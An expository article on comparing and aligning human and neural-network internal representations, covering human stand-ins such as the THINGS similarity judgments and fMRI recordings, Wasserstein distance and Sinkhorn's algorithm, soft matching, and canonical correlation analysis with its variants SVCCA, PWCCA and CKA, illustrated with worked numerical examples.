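# Aligning human and AI internal representations with optimal transport and canonical correlation analysis

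## What stands in for a human's internal representation

When a person and a neural network process the same photograph of a dog, each ends up in an internal state, which is a pattern of firing cells in the person and a list of numbers in the network. Researchers in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning study representational alignment, the degree to which two systems encode the same inputs in similar ways. Attempts to measure or increase it often use optimal transport or canonical correlation analysis (CCA). Optimal transport compares whole clouds of points by finding the most efficient way to move one onto the other. CCA looks for combinations of measurements in one system that rise and fall together with combinations in the other. Both methods need numbers from both systems, but only the network's can be read directly from its internal state.

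A system's latent representation of an input is the list of numbers it uses internally to encode that input, and its latent space is the space of all such lists. A toy system might encode each object with two numbers, one for size and one for how mechanical the object is. If it places a dog at (1, 0), a cow at (4, 0) and a car at (4, 4), the distance is 3 between dog and cow, 4 between cow and car, and 5 between dog and car. Real networks use hundreds or thousands of numbers, and few of them have such a clear meaning, but the geometry works the same way.

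A programmer can print a network's internal representation, but a person's has to be inferred. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the human state as the activity of all the neurons while the person looks at the image, which researchers can reach only through measurement. They infer a set of vectors from the measurements and use those in the comparison. Every method therefore works with a human stand-in, meaning data or a model that takes the place of the latent representation nobody can observe. Researchers use similarity judgments, brain recordings or a second neural network, and the choice matters more than the word "human" in a paper's title would suggest.

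### Similarity judgments

The largest set of judgments comes from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 nameable objects. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, report 4.70 million judgments from 12,340 people recruited online. In each trial, a person sees three photographs and clicks on the odd one out, which amounts to choosing the most similar pair. The researchers do not tell people what counts as odd.

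The third object in a triplet provides context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a tomato shown with a lipstick and a rock. A person may pair the tomato with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because both can be thrown. The 1,854 objects form 1.06 billion possible triplets, so 4.7 million judgments cover less than half a per cent, and a model has to predict the rest.

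That model is SPoSE (sparse positive similarity embedding), which Zheng and colleagues introduced. It gives each object $i$ a vector $x_i$ of non-negative numbers and takes the dot product of two vectors, $S_{ij} = \sum_f x_{if}x_{jf}$, as the similarity of the two objects. The probability that a person picks $i$ and $j$ as the most similar pair out of $i$, $j$ and $k$ is then

$$P(i,j) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}.$$

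Suppose the similarity is 2 for tomato and lipstick, 1 for tomato and rock, and 0 for lipstick and rock. The model then predicts that 67 per cent of choices pair the tomato with the lipstick, 24 per cent pair the tomato with the rock, and 9 per cent pair the lipstick with the rock. Replacing the rock with another object can change how often people pair the tomato with the lipstick, but only by changing the similarities of the other two pairs, because the similarity of tomato and lipstick is fixed.

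To fit the vectors, a computer minimises the following quantity, given here as in *VICE* (2022), a later paper on the same task (the 2019 paper prints the first term without its minus sign):

$$-\log p(\text{choices} \mid X) + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{f} |x_{if}|, \qquad X \ge 0.$$

The first term is small when the model gives high probability to the choices people made. The second pushes most numbers towards zero, and the researchers tune its weight $\lambda$ on held-out judgments. Dot products do not change when all the vectors rotate together, so without the constraints, infinitely many sets of axes would fit the choices equally well. Sparsity and non-negativity pick out axes that people can often name, such as "colorful" or "animal-related".

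The judgments do not completely determine the dimensions. Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions on a smaller set of 1.45 million judgments and kept 49 after discarding those that had shrunk to almost nothing. When they repeated the fit from other random starting points, they got between 47 and 50 dimensions, and only about 39 dimensions in any one fit had a counterpart in another that correlated at 0.8 or more. Hebart and colleagues got 66 dimensions from the full dataset.

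The 66-dimensional embedding predicts 64.1 per cent of choices, whereas guessing would get a third right. Because people disagree with one another, no single set of predictions could exceed roughly 68 per cent, so the embedding captures most of what the population shares. But when the same person saw the same triplet twice, the two answers agreed 86 per cent of the time. That figure is an upper bound, since the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later. Even so, much of the apparent noise in the pooled data is probably stable differences between individuals. The embedding averages these away, so it may not describe any one person. It also misses anything that people encode about an object but do not use when they compare photographs.

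Some later papers are less careful and describe the embedding in stronger terms than its fit supports. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) uses it as a "ground-truth human semantic space", and *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) interprets the embedding's dimensions as that latent structure. The embedding is a good statistical model of pooled choices in one task, and its axes depend partly on a penalty term.

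### Brain recordings

Brain recordings come closer to the internal state, at least physically. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that lag neural activity by a few seconds. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, which are 2 millimetres on a side in the THINGS recordings. For each image, the researchers estimate one response strength per voxel. The list of these strengths is the fMRI response vector, the brain's counterpart to a network's list of activations.

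Hebart and colleagues scanned three people, who each saw 8,740 images of 720 objects over 12 sessions. Each image stayed on the screen for half a second, and a new one appeared every 4.5 seconds. The blood response lasts longer than that interval, so the responses to successive images overlap. The researchers used regression to separate them. For each voxel, they chose the best-fitting of 20 possible response shapes and then estimated how strongly the voxel responded to each image. The vector for each image therefore consists of estimates from a fitted model.

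The signal is also noisy, because head movement, heartbeat, breathing and the scanner itself all leave traces in it. Averaging responses over repeated showings of an image reduces this noise, and the three participants saw 100 of the images once in each of the twelve sessions. For these averaged responses, a perfect model could explain up to 80 per cent of the variance in early visual cortex. If the noise is independent from one showing to the next, the limit for a single showing is about 25 per cent, and participants saw each of the other 8,640 images only once. Hebart and colleagues accepted this to cover more images and because repetition introduces effects of adaptation and memory. *CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience*, which builds on the same image collection, has four participants with 33 to 36 sessions each and 4,320 images, and nobody has done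 anything similar with thousands of people.

More scanning reduces noise but does not increase spatial resolution. Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013) point out in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* that each voxel reflects a local average of neural activity over space and time. Two objects that excite different cells in the same voxel can therefore produce the same reading.

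Mur and colleagues also compared two human stand-ins with each other, which few studies of human and machine representations do. For each pair of 96 photographs, they calculated one dissimilarity from fMRI patterns in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, averaged over four people. They calculated another from the arrangements of 16 people who placed similar photographs close together on a screen. The two sets of dissimilarities correlated at 0.39. Both separated animate from inanimate things, but the judgments also separated humans from other animals and natural from artificial objects, distinctions that were much weaker in the brain data.

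Noise lowers any such correlation, so 0.39 understates the true agreement. But noise cannot fully explain the low correlation, because the human brain data matched recordings from the same region in monkeys better than they matched human judgments, even after Mur and colleagues had added noise to equalise the datasets. A network trained to match human brain recordings would therefore have a different target from one trained to match human judgments.

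### A surrogate network

Collecting human data of either kind takes money and time. In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025) cite the expense and difficulty of collecting internal data from people as a reason to compare behaviour instead. Another option is to substitute a surrogate network for the human and treat its hidden state as the human's latent representation. BiCA, the 2025 proposal that combines optimal transport and CCA in one training loss, does this. A surrogate is convenient because it produces a complete, noise-free vector for any input, as many times as needed.

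Model ratings can substitute well for human ones. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, asked models that handle both images and text to rate how similar two rocks look, for all 64,620 pairs of 360 photographs. They turned the ratings into coordinates by multidimensional scaling, which places items so that pairs rated more similar are closer together. They then used the coordinates to predict how people sort rocks into geological types. Coordinates from two of the models, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, predicted the sorting better than coordinates from human ratings. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the models capture a "denoised" version of human perception, which is plausible because most pairs had only one or two human ratings.

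The match was still uneven. In an eight-dimensional space, GPT-4o's coordinates correlated strongly with human ones for lightness (0.93) but weakly for red versus green hue (0.32). Sanders and colleagues could find this gap because they had human measurements to check against, which an experiment with only a surrogate lacks.

Their result also concerns the ratings a model gives and provides little evidence about its hidden state. Muttenthaler and colleagues compare this to sorting algorithms, since quicksort and bubblesort return the same sorted list by very different steps. A surrogate could reproduce every human choice and still encode the objects in a way no human does. Calling its hidden state a human representation is an assumption that agreement in behaviour cannot establish.

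### Comparing distances instead of coordinates

Whatever stands in for the human representation, its numbers rarely correspond one-to-one with the network's. An fMRI vector may have hundreds of voxels and a network layer thousands of units, with no voxel matching any particular unit. Comparing relations within each system avoids this problem. In 1970 Shepard and Chipman proposed looking for a match between two sets of relations among the same objects, which they called a second-order isomorphism. In 2008 Kriegeskorte and colleagues turned the idea into a general method for neuroscience. One of its first uses was to compare object representations in human brains, recorded by fMRI, with those in monkey brains, recorded by electrodes.

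The method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), starts from a dissimilarity matrix, a table of how different each pair of inputs is within one system. For the toy system above, the entries are 3, 4 and 5. In *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) build one such matrix from the THINGS embedding and another from a network's last hidden layer. Each matrix is symmetric, so they use only the entries above the diagonal, about 1.7 million for 1,854 objects. They put each matrix's entries in a list and correlate the two lists.

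Like CCA, this requires paired data, meaning representations from both systems for the same inputs, with the correspondence known. Data are unpaired if the two systems received different inputs or if nobody recorded which representations belong together. In a second toy system, dog and cow are 5 apart, cow and car are 4 apart, and dog and car are 3 apart. With the labels, RSA gives a correlation of −1 with the first system, the worst possible score. Without them, both systems are the same triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, so a perfect match exists, but it matches dog to dog and cow to car. Some forms of optimal transport are designed to find this kind of match.

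Comparing representations by their distances also discards some information. Rotating the first toy system by a quarter turn moves the dog to (0, 1), the cow to (0, 4) and the car to (−4, 4), but the distances between them stay the same, so RSA still gives a perfect score. Doubling all the distances also leaves the correlation at 1. A change to a representation that leaves a score unchanged is called an invariance of that score, and each score has its own invariances. A rank correlation between distance matrices is unchanged by any stretching that keeps the distances in the same order. Dot products are unchanged by a rotation but can change when the origin shifts.

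Whether two systems count as similar can depend on which differences a measure ignores. Muttenthaler and colleagues imagine one system that devotes 99 per cent of its neurons to signal A and 1 per cent to signal B, and another with the proportions swapped. A regression that predicts one system from the other scores them as identical because each contains both signals, while RSA scores them as very dissimilar because different signals dominate the distances. Both results are valid because the methods measure different things. RSA also doesn't show why two objects lie close together. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, observe that a dog might lie near a cow because of animacy, naturalness, size or shape, and the matrix alone doesn't show which.

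### Measuring a mismatch and training to reduce it

Computing an RSA score changes neither system, but training a network to raise the score changes the network. Training needs a score that responds smoothly to small changes in the network's parameters, so the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two matrices works but a rank correlation doesn't. Training also calls for a stricter test. In high-dimensional spaces, a flexible enough function can probably map one set of points onto another whether or not they have much in common, so Muttenthaler and colleagues insist on checking the result against measurements that weren't used in training. Since nobody can adjust the person, only the network moves towards the stand-in, and anything the stand-in gets wrong about people becomes part of the target.

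Representational alignment is also distinct from the usual sense of "alignment" in AI safety, which is agreement in values or goals. A doctor and a poisoner may represent drugs and doses in much the same way but have different goals. Muttenthaler and colleagues treat value alignment as a separate problem and suggest that human-like representations might help as groundwork for it. However, a score computed from odd-one-out choices among objects such as tomatoes and lipsticks contains no information about what a system will try to do.

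## The Wasserstein distance between two sets of representations

Unlike RSA, optimal transport can compare unpaired data. In 1781 Gaspard Monge posed the transport problem of moving soil from cuttings to embankments with as little effort as possible. He required all the soil from one spot to go to a single destination. In 1942 Leonid Kantorovich allowed the soil to be split among several destinations, which turned the problem into a linear program, which computers solve routinely.

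### Transport plans and W2

Suppose a human stand-in supplies $n$ points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a network supplies $m$ points $y_1, \dots, y_m$ in the same space. Give each human point a weight of $1/n$ and each network point a weight of $1/m$, so that both sets weigh 1 in total. A transport plan is a table $P$ whose entry $P_{ij}$ is the amount of weight that moves from $x_i$ to $y_j$. No entry can be negative, each row has to add up to $1/n$, and each column has to add up to $1/m$. Moving a unit of weight costs the square of the distance it travels, and the squared Wasserstein distance is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

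$$W_2^2 = \min_{P} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\|x_i - y_j\|^2.$$

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, describe the human points as warehouses that send stock and the network points as warehouses that receive it. A sender may split its stock between several receivers, but when the two sets have the same size, splitting is never cheaper than the best one-to-one matching.

Take three human values, 0, 2 and 4, and three AI values, 1, 3 and 8. The cheapest plan matches them in order of size, so

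$$W_2^2 = \frac{(0-1)^2 + (2-3)^2 + (4-8)^2}{3} = \frac{1+1+16}{3} = 6,$$

and W2 is about 2.45. Sending 0 to 3 and 2 to 1 instead would raise the cost to 8.67. On a line, the sorted matching always wins. If $a<b$ and $c<d$, sending $a$ to $d$ and $b$ to $c$ costs $2(b-a)(d-c)$ more than sending $a$ to $c$ and $b$ to $d$, so uncrossing two routes never raises the cost. In two or more dimensions there is no such order, and a solver has to search for the best plan.

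If the AI set has only the values 1 and 3, some weight has to split:

| | AI value 1 | AI value 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human value 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Human value 2 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Human value 4 | 0 | 1/3 |

Every move in this plan covers a distance of 1, so the squared distance is also 1.

For two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, no search is necessary:

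$$W_2^2 = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\big(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\right).$$

The second term is the square of the Bures metric. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) covers both this metric and the Gaussian case. In one dimension, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. The human values above have mean 2 and standard deviation 1.63, and the AI values have mean 4 and standard deviation 2.94, so the formula gives 4 + 1.72 = 5.72, a little under the exact 6. The formula never overestimates, because Gaussians have the smallest W2 among all distributions with given means and covariances. But the underestimate can be serious. For example, a set with equal numbers of −1s and 1s has the same mean and standard deviation as a standard bell curve, so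 the formula gives zero even though the set has two clusters and the bell curve has a single peak.

### Sinkhorn's algorithm

Exact solvers are slow for large sets. Khosla and Williams put the time for $n$ points at the order of $n^3 \log n$, so doubling the number of points makes the calculation more than eight times as long, and a training run has to repeat it at every step. The usual remedy is entropic regularisation, which adds a term that favours spreading the weight out:

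$$\min_{P} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} C_{ij} + \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} \log P_{ij}, \qquad C_{ij} = \|x_i - y_j\|^2.$$

*A Survey on Optimal Transport for Machine Learning* (2021) credits Marco Cuturi with the result that makes this useful. The solution is unique, and multiplying each row and each column of the table with entries $e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}$ by a suitable number produces it. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds those numbers by rescaling the rows and columns in turn. With human values 0 and 2, AI values 1 and 3, and $\varepsilon = 4$, the costs are (1, 9) in the first row and (1, 1) in the second, and the calculation is as follows.

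1. Replace each cost $C$ by $e^{-C/4}$. The rows become (0.78, 0.11) and (0.78, 0.78), with large entries for cheap moves.
2. Multiply each row by whatever makes it add up to 1/2. The rows become (0.44, 0.06) and (0.25, 0.25).
3. Do the same for the columns, which currently add up to 0.69 and 0.31. The result is (0.32, 0.10) and (0.18, 0.40), and now the rows are slightly off again.
4. Repeat the two corrections until both sets of totals hold. The table settles at (0.37, 0.13) and (0.13, 0.37).

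These are simple operations on whole tables, and as *Entropic Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2015) notes, they run fully in parallel.

Entropic regularization blurs the plan. The exact plan sends 0 to 1 and 2 to 3 at a transport cost of 1, while the blurred plan at $\varepsilon = 4$ sends about a quarter of the weight the wrong way and has a cost of 2.08. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 1 reduces the cost to 1.07, but smaller values need more iterations. Blurring also gives a set a positive cost against itself, which is 1.08 for the values 0 and 2 at $\varepsilon = 4$. Sinkhorn divergences correct for this by subtracting half of each set's cost against itself.

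### Training a network with W2

To train on W2, a computer needs to know how the distance changes when a network output $y_j$ moves slightly. It can treat the plan as fixed while working this out, because at the optimum a small change in the plan has no first-order effect on the objective. The gradient is then

$$\frac{\partial W_2^2}{\partial y_j} = 2\sum_i P_{ij}\,(y_j - x_i).$$

In the example with 0, 2, 4 and 1, 3, 8, the gradients are 0.67, 0.67 and 2.67. Backpropagation carries these gradients to the network's parameters, and the training step moves each output towards its partner, with the strongest push on the outlier at 8. The computer then solves for a new plan. If two plans tie for the minimum, the exact distance has no single gradient, which is another reason to add the entropy term.

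In practice, each training step uses a small batch of points instead of the full sets, which biases the distance upwards. Suppose the human and AI distributions are identical, with half of the values at 0 and half at 2, so the true distance is zero. With batches of one point from each side, the two points differ half of the time, and their squared distance is then 4, so the average squared distance is 2. This average falls to 1.5 for batches of two and to 0.23 for batches of a hundred. For a network that always outputs 1, the squared distance is 1 at every batch size. With batches of four or fewer, a network that has collapsed to a single value would therefore have a lower average squared distance than one that matches the human distribution perfectly, so training would favor the collapsed network.

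In *Model alignment using inter-modal bridges*, Gholamzadeh and Sajid (2025) mapped image representations onto text representations, comparing plans computed batch by batch with a single plan for the whole dataset. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the batch version did not converge within its 18-hour limit. They attribute this to the time spent recomputing costs and plans at every step, so the failure is stronger evidence of slow computation than of bias.

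The problem gets worse with more dimensions. If two sets of $n$ points come from the same distribution spread over $d$ dimensions, with $d$ above 4, the measured W2 shrinks only about as fast as $n^{-1/d}$. Halving it therefore takes $2^d$ times as many points, or about a thousand times as many in 10 dimensions. In the 66 dimensions of the THINGS embedding, the factor would be about $7 \times 10^{19}$ if the objects spread out in every direction. Real representations tend to lie near surfaces of much lower dimension, and that lower dimension then determines the rate. Even so, a W2 value is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the distance between two random halves of the human data with the same number of points.

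### Shared coordinates and ignored pairings

The distance $\|x_i - y_j\|$ makes sense only if both points lie in the same coordinate system. It is undefined for vectors with different numbers of dimensions, and having the same number doesn't guarantee that the coordinates correspond. Rotating the toy system from the previous section by a quarter turn left its RSA score perfect, but the squared W2 distance between the original and rotated versions is 24.7. The optimal plan mismatches every object, pairing the dog with the rotated car, the cow with the rotated dog and the car with the rotated cow.

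Researchers can learn a function that maps one system's representations into the other's space, or compare only distances within each space, as the Gromov-Wasserstein distance does. Gholamzadeh and Sajid instead compute the transport costs from a few known image-text pairs. For each known pair, they add the distance from the image being matched to the pair's image and the distance from the pair's text to the target text. The "bridge cost" is the smallest of these sums. This gave more accurate matches than two other ways of setting the costs, but it requires some paired data.

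W2 also does not depend on which input produced which point. If a person's values for dog, cow and car are 0, 2 and 4 and a network's are 4, 0 and 2, the two sets are identical and W2 is zero, even though every object's value differs between the person and the network. Matching each object with itself gives an average squared error of 8.

This error can never be smaller than the squared W2. With $n$ paired points, one permissible plan sends each $x_i$ entirely to its own partner $y_i$, so that $P_{ii} = 1/n$ and all other entries are zero. Its cost is the paired error, and the cheapest plan costs no more than this one:

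$$W_2^2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x_i - y_i\|^2.$$

Reducing the paired error to zero therefore also reduces W2 to zero, but the paired error can be above zero even when W2 is zero. The paired error is usually the better training objective when reliable pairs are available in a shared space and individual inputs matter. W2 is the better choice when the person and the network saw different images, when the record of pairs is lost or full of mistakes, or when the question is whether the network covers the same range of representations as people do.

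The Wasserstein distance W2 can also help when pairs are known but noisy. Suppose an image's true value is 0 or 4 with equal probability and a brain recording doesn't show which. Always answering 2 gives a squared error of 4, while guessing 0 or 4 at random gives 8 on average, so training on the paired error favours 2, a value that no image has. W2 is lower for the random guesses because they reproduce the right distribution. A loss can combine the paired error with W2.

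### Matching units instead of images

Khosla and Williams apply transport to the units of a network. They show the same $M$ images to two systems and describe each unit, whether an artificial neuron or a voxel, by its $M$ responses. Each unit is then a point in a space with one axis per image. Both systems share this space because they see the same images, which solves the coordinate problem. An unlabelled method is suitable because nobody knows which unit in one system corresponds to which in the other. The soft-matching distance is W2 between the two sets of units. If the responses of each unit have mean zero and unit length, the same transport plan also maximises the average correlation between matched units.

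The row and column totals keep large networks from looking similar to everything. Khosla and Williams give an example with two three-unit networks that have nothing in common and a third network containing all six units. If each unit in a small network is matched to its most similar unit in the large one, both small networks match the large network perfectly, which wrongly suggests that they match each other. Soft matching must use every unit of the large network, so it gives each small network a score of 0.5.

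To compare networks with people, they used the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of fMRI recordings, and selected the 1,000 images that four participants had each seen three times. They compared the second-to-last layer of four image-recognition networks with three streams of the visual system: the ventral stream, traditionally linked to recognising objects, and the dorsal and lateral streams, linked to action and social perception. Linear regression from network to brain scored the networks and streams similarly. Under soft matching, all four networks were closest to the ventral stream, and two convolutional networks were closer to it than the transformers were.

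Khosla and Williams count this pattern in favour of their measure, because networks trained to recognise objects should resemble the object stream most. The check is reasonable, but it relies on an expectation about the answer. Convolutional networks may also have the advantage for another reason. Soft matching changes when a representation rotates, since rotation mixes the responses of different units. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, cite earlier evidence that the main internal pathway of a transformer has no preferred axes. When they allowed rotations before matching two transformers, ViT-MAE Base and ViT-MAE Huge, the correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.79. A transformer could therefore score badly against the brain because of its axes and still contain much the same information.

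Shah and Khosla also matched human brains with each other, extending the method to choose region pairs and voxel pairs together. Across four participants from the same dataset, voxels in one brain predicted held-out responses in another with an average correlation of 0.20 to 0.24. When they shuffled the region pairs, the average fell to between 0.11 and 0.14. Two human visual systems therefore agree only modestly at the level of voxels, partly because fMRI is noisy, and a network's low score has to be compared with this human baseline.

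Two systems can also share all their features and still score low because each unit mixes several features. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) show that if each unit in one system responds to a single feature and each unit in the other mixes $n$ uncorrelated features equally, the best match has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.58 for three features. They also trained pairs of small networks from different random starts to encode 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 units. They then replaced the units with features recovered by a sparse autoencoder, a network designed to separate such mixtures. This raised the soft-matching score sharply for the two larger sizes and lowered it for the smallest, in which the two networks had few features in common.

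Sensitivity to individual units doesn't necessarily make a measure better either. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested how well several scores separate families among 35 vision models that differ in architecture and training method. They measured separation as the difference between average similarity within families and average similarity between families, in standard deviations. RSA, which rotations don't affect, scored 3.95, while soft matching scored 3.59.

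### Moving brain responses onto images

A more direct use of W2 keeps the images as the points. Xiao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Brain-Image Alignment*, also used the Natural Scenes Dataset, with the four participants who had completed every session. They trained an encoder to map fMRI responses into the latent space of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, which gave the brain and AI representations common coordinates. CLIP stayed fixed, so training moved the brain representations towards the AI's. The loss was the transport cost between a batch of encoded brain responses and the CLIP vectors of the images.

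To test the encoder, they fed its output to Shikra, a language model that normally takes images, and asked it to describe what the person had seen. They scored the descriptions of 982 images, all from one participant, against human captions. With the same architecture trained on the paired error instead, transport scored higher on all ten measures:

| Training data and loss | BLEU-1 | CIDEr | Average gain over ten measures |
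|---|---|---|---|
| One person, paired error | 57.3 | 51.5 | |
| One person, transport | 63.3 | 71.5 | 6.28 points |
| Four people, paired error | 59.0 | 58.8 | |
| Four people, transport | 64.1 | 72.9 | 4.27 points |
| Actual image, no brain data | 82.4 | 161.4 | |

BLEU-1 counts shared words, and CIDEr gives more weight to informative phrases. Xiao and colleagues report the average gains as percentages, but the gains are differences in points. CIDEr alone contributes about a third of each average gain.

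The improvement is large, but the theory behind it is not correct as stated. Xiao and colleagues observe that the paired error is the transport cost with the plan fixed to the true pairs, and conclude that transport captures everything the paired error does and more. The bound above suggests the opposite, because freeing the plan can only lower the cost and removes the penalty for swapping two images in a batch. As further evidence, they show that transport produces correlations between brain responses and the vectors of other images. These correlations could reflect shared content, but they could equally mean that the encoder confuses similar images.

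Something else must explain the better captions, and a plausible candidate is how the two losses handle noisy pairs. Noisy pairs pull an encoder trained on the paired error towards average predictions, so it would give Shikra vectors with too little spread, unlike those of any real image. Transport penalises the missing spread, although small batches would work against this. Comparing the spread of the two encoders' outputs would test this explanation, and counting how often each brain response lies closest to its own image would show whether training preserved the pairings. Trimming is probably not the main cause. The loss could move only part of the weight and leave out the most distant matches, in which case it is no longer exactly the squared W2. This might protect training from noisy recordings, but performance held up once the share of weight moved exceeded roughly 0.3.

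## Canonical correlation analysis of paired representations

W2 needs shared coordinates and ignores which input produced which point. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) needs paired data, but the two systems can have different coordinates and different numbers of dimensions. For the earlier lists of 0, 2 and 4 in a person and 4, 0 and 2 in a network, W2 was zero, but the correlation is −0.5. CCA gives 0.5 because it can flip the sign of either list.

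Harold Hotelling introduced canonical correlation analysis (CCA) in 1936. *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Bykhovskaya and Gorin, 2024) describes it as a companion to principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions in which a single dataset varies most, while CCA finds what two datasets have in common.

### Computing the canonical correlations

Let $X$ be a table with one row for each of $n$ inputs and one column for each of the $p$ dimensions of the human stand-in. Let $Y$ be the same kind of table for the network, with $q$ columns. A weighted sum of the columns of $X$ gives one number per input, as does a weighted sum of the columns of $Y$. The first canonical correlation is the highest correlation between these two lists of numbers that any choice of weights can produce. Each later one is the highest correlation that new weighted sums can produce if they are uncorrelated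 with all the earlier ones, and the number of canonical correlations is the smaller of $p$ and $q$. All of them can be computed together in four steps.

1. Centre the data by subtracting each column's mean.
2. Whiten each side. If $\Sigma_X$ is the covariance matrix of $X$, multiplying $X$ by $\Sigma_X^{-1/2}$ gives columns that have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another.
3. Compute the covariances between the whitened columns of the two sides, $M = \Sigma_X^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{XY}\,\Sigma_Y^{-1/2}$.
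4. Take the singular values of $M$. These are the canonical correlations $\rho_1 \ge \rho_2 \ge \dots$, and the singular vectors give the weights on the whitened columns.

After whitening, any combination whose weights form a vector of length 1 has variance 1. The covariance of two such combinations, $u^\top M v$, is therefore also their correlation, and its largest possible value is the largest singular value of $M$.

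Suppose a person encodes objects by size and by how mechanical they are. Over many objects, these two numbers are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 2 and 1. An AI system also uses two uncorrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. The covariances between the two systems, with human numbers in rows and AI numbers in columns, are

$$\Sigma_{XY} = \begin{pmatrix} 3.6 & 0.3 \\ 0.9 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

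The numbers within each system are uncorrelated, so whitening only divides each entry by the two standard deviations involved (3.6 divided by 2 × 3 is 0.6). No human number has a correlation above 0.6 with any AI number, but the singular values of $M$ are 0.9 and 0.3. Adding the two standardised numbers on each side gives the correlation of 0.9, and subtracting them gives 0.3. To get a single score, researchers usually average the correlations (0.6 here) or their squares (0.45).

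### Stretching a dimension by 100

Now suppose the AI copies the person's two numbers but multiplies size by 100 and the mechanical number by 0.01. Whitening divides each number by its own standard deviation, which undoes both changes. $M$ becomes the identity matrix, and both canonical correlations are 1. The correlations are also 1 for any other invertible linear map, including one that mixes the dimensions.

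The distances, however, change completely. In the toy system from the first section, the dog was at (1, 0), the cow at (4, 0) and the car at (4, 4). The AI puts them at (100, 0), (400, 0) and (400, 0.04). The cow and the car, which were 4 apart, are now 0.04 apart, while the dog is 300 away from both. The RSA correlation between the human and AI distances is zero. If both had to pick the odd one out by distance, the person would pick the car and the AI the dog.

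Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, defend CCA's invariance to stretching for comparing network layers. A layer's output typically goes through a linear map next, so the next layer's weights can undo any stretching. This is a good reason to use CCA to study what information a later layer could extract, but a weaker one for testing whether an AI system and people treat the same things as similar, since people's similarity judgments depend on how much weight each dimension has.

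Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, object to the invariance even for comparing networks. Training by gradient descent is sensitive to scale and learns along high-variance directions first. Networks trained from different random starts also develop similar large principal components, and a measure that ignores scale cannot distinguish these from small ones. They also point out that if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, some linear combination of its units can normally reproduce any list of values across those inputs. All such layers therefore get the same score, whatever they encode. DuPre and Poline (2019), in *An overview of functional alignment in artificial and biological neural networks*, add that voxels often outnumber images in brain imaging, so the same problem arises there.

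### SVCCA and PWCCA

Two variants try to reduce the influence of low-variance directions. SVCCA (singular vector CCA) first applies PCA to each system's representations and keeps only enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance, often 99 per cent. PWCCA (projection-weighted CCA), which Morcos and colleagues proposed, keeps all the canonical correlations but gives more weight to those whose combinations account for more of one system's activity. If the correlations are 0.9 and 0.3 and the first has nine times the weight of the second, the score is 0.84, compared with an unweighted mean of 0.6.

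Neither variant detects the stretched code. In PWCCA, every correlation is 1, so their weighted average is also 1. SVCCA drops the AI's shrunken dimension because it falls below the threshold, leaving a single component that matches the human size dimension perfectly. The usual formula divides by the number of components on the smaller side, so the score is again 1, even though the AI has in effect lost a dimension.

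SVCCA can also understate similarity. Suppose two systems contain the same uncorrelated signals, A and B, but A has 10,000 times the variance of B in the first system and B has 10,000 times the variance of A in the second. Plain CCA gives a perfect score, but SVCCA gives zero because it keeps only A from the first system and only B from the second.

### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith and colleagues instead proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA), which skips the whitening. For centred data, its linear form is

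$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every unit in one system and every unit in the other, up to a constant. It also equals the sum of products between two tables of dot products, one for each system, with an entry for each pair of inputs. CKA is therefore a close relative of RSA that uses dot products in place of distances. In terms of principal components, the mean squared canonical correlation counts every component equally, while CKA weights each by the variance it explains.

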